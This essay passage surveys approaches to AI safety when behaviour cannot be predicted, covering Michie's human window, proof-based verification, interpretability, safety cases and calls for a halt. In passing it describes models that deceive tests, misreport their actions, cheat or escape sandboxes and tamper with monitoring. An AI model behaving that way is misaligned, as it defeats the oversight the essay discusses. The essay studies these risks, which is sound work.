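Stafford Beer was content to regulate a system by its performance without looking inside it. In the early 1970s, he applied his ideas to the Chilean economy in Project Cybersyn, which Pickering discusses in The Santiago Boys' 2022 interview *Andy Pickering*. Production units sent figures to a control room in Santiago, where people were supposed to study forecasts and keep revising their models.

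This approach doesn't require anyone to predict behaviour far ahead, but it assumes that trouble will show up in the figures early enough to correct, and that people can survive the mistakes they learn from. Those assumptions are reasonable for a factory whose output slips over several weeks. They are much less reasonable for a machine that can do serious damage in an afternoon, or for a rare failure whose first occurrence is a disaster.

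Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, argued that the programs people depend on should be built to stay within a "human window", where people can follow how they work. A program can fall outside this window by calculating far more than a person could check, or by looking up answers in a table too large for anyone to learn.

Chess is an example of the second kind. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne played a queen against a computer's rook, a position the queen's side can win with perfect play. The computer looked up the best defence in a complete table, and Browne failed to win within 50 moves on his first attempt. The table determined the computer's every move, but it contained no reasons a player could learn from.

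Michie did not object to search, but in 1988 he proposed that the best kind of learning program would express what it had found in a form that taught people to do the task better. People can at least read the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres. Michie's approach assumes that every machine people need has a description they can follow, and that someone can find it. Von Neumann doubted this for machines that recognise visual likeness, and people who insist on readable programs may have to do without some of the most capable ones.

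### Proof and inspection

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers should provide proofs that their AI systems meet a safety specification. The specification defines which effects on the system's surroundings are acceptable, and a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions cause those effects. A verifier then proves that, according to the model, the system meets the specification, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

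This can work even if nobody can predict what the AI system will do. A network could propose plans in ways no one understands, while a simple checker rejects every plan that lacks a valid proof. Mathematicians can likewise accept AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying matrices because they can check it. The scheme does assume that the relevant part of the world is predictable, and that someone can write down both how it works and what people want from it.

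That assumption is hard to meet outside mathematics. In Lem's story, the regulator's medicine would have been proved safe under a world model that left out the baldness treatment. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. Proofs may still be practical for narrow tasks in well-understood surroundings, as they were for seL4.

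Amodei puts more hope in looking inside a system before relying on it. *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes the long-term aim as something like a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Such a scan could catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. This approach assumes that behaviour is easier to predict from a network's internal workings than from samples of its output, and that researchers can find the parts that matter. The best current tools leave most of a large model unexplained.

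Developers have begun to let outsiders assess their models. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Goodfire, which will use interpretability tools to study models during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that they had less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

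Inspection can lose its value if developers train a model until it passes, because training may then find a network whose problems the inspection doesn't detect. OpenAI's guidelines try to avoid a similar problem with the reasoning that models write out as they work. The Indian Express reports that under these guidelines, automated graders should not see the reasoning, so that training doesn't make it harder to monitor.

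### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before developers continue any large reinforcement learning run.

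卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that OpenAI's safety guidelines cover how developers train, confine and monitor a model. Someone from another team must look for flaws in the case for a training run and write a dissenting report. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. These rules are based on the assumption that people can limit the harm a model does even if they can't predict its behaviour in detail.

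OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make such a case as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An aircraft engineer can use what is known about similar parts in earlier aircraft, but a developer who expects each new model to behave in new ways has less reason to rely on the previous model's record.

Several layers of protection can partly make up for not being able to deduce a machine's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four, and says that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. If each of four layers missed one harmful action in 100, and the layers failed independently, all four would miss only one in 100 million. But if one harmful action in 1,000 is of a kind that defeats every layer, the combined miss rate is at least one in 1,000. An agent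 that finds a way out of its sandbox may also be able to interfere with the monitoring, so developers can't assume the layers fail independently.

The quality of a safety case also depends on whether anyone acts on bad test results. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi thought the safety-case proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but did not know whether it would be enough.

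Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. They argued that even a system that follows human intentions could escape human control if it became far too capable for people to understand. Their proposal is close to Michie's idea of a human window, though they would let the limits rise as safety techniques improve.

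They suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of a model's loss. Developers can often forecast the loss before a large training run, so they could tell in advance whether a model was likely to cross a limit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also shows very little about how a model behaves.

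### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers should stop building ever more capable systems of this kind, and want an international agreement to enforce the halt. They argue that engineers could not rely on studying failures to improve a superhuman AI, as they normally do with a technology, because its first serious failure could leave nobody able to correct it. Any earlier test would involve a weaker system, or one that had no real opportunity to take control, so a record without failures would be weak evidence of how a superhuman AI would behave when it had that opportunity.

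Yudkowsky and Soares strongly doubt that anyone can predict what a trained network will do, yet they confidently predict that superhuman systems would cause human extinction. These views are compatible in principle, since a beginner can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but can expect to lose the game. However, the beginner knows that the grandmaster is trying to win, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that superhuman systems would pursue goals that conflict with human survival. They argue that training rewards behaviour without determining what a system will ultimately aim for, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the system's aims were what people wanted.

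Fine-tuning GPT-4o on flawed code had unexpected effects, which gives this some support because it shows that training can change more than developers intend. But it doesn't show that harmful aims are nearly inevitable, or that developers couldn't find and correct them in time. METR found that agents cheat but don't seem to seek lasting power. That is mildly reassuring about current systems, though it doesn't establish what much more capable ones would do.
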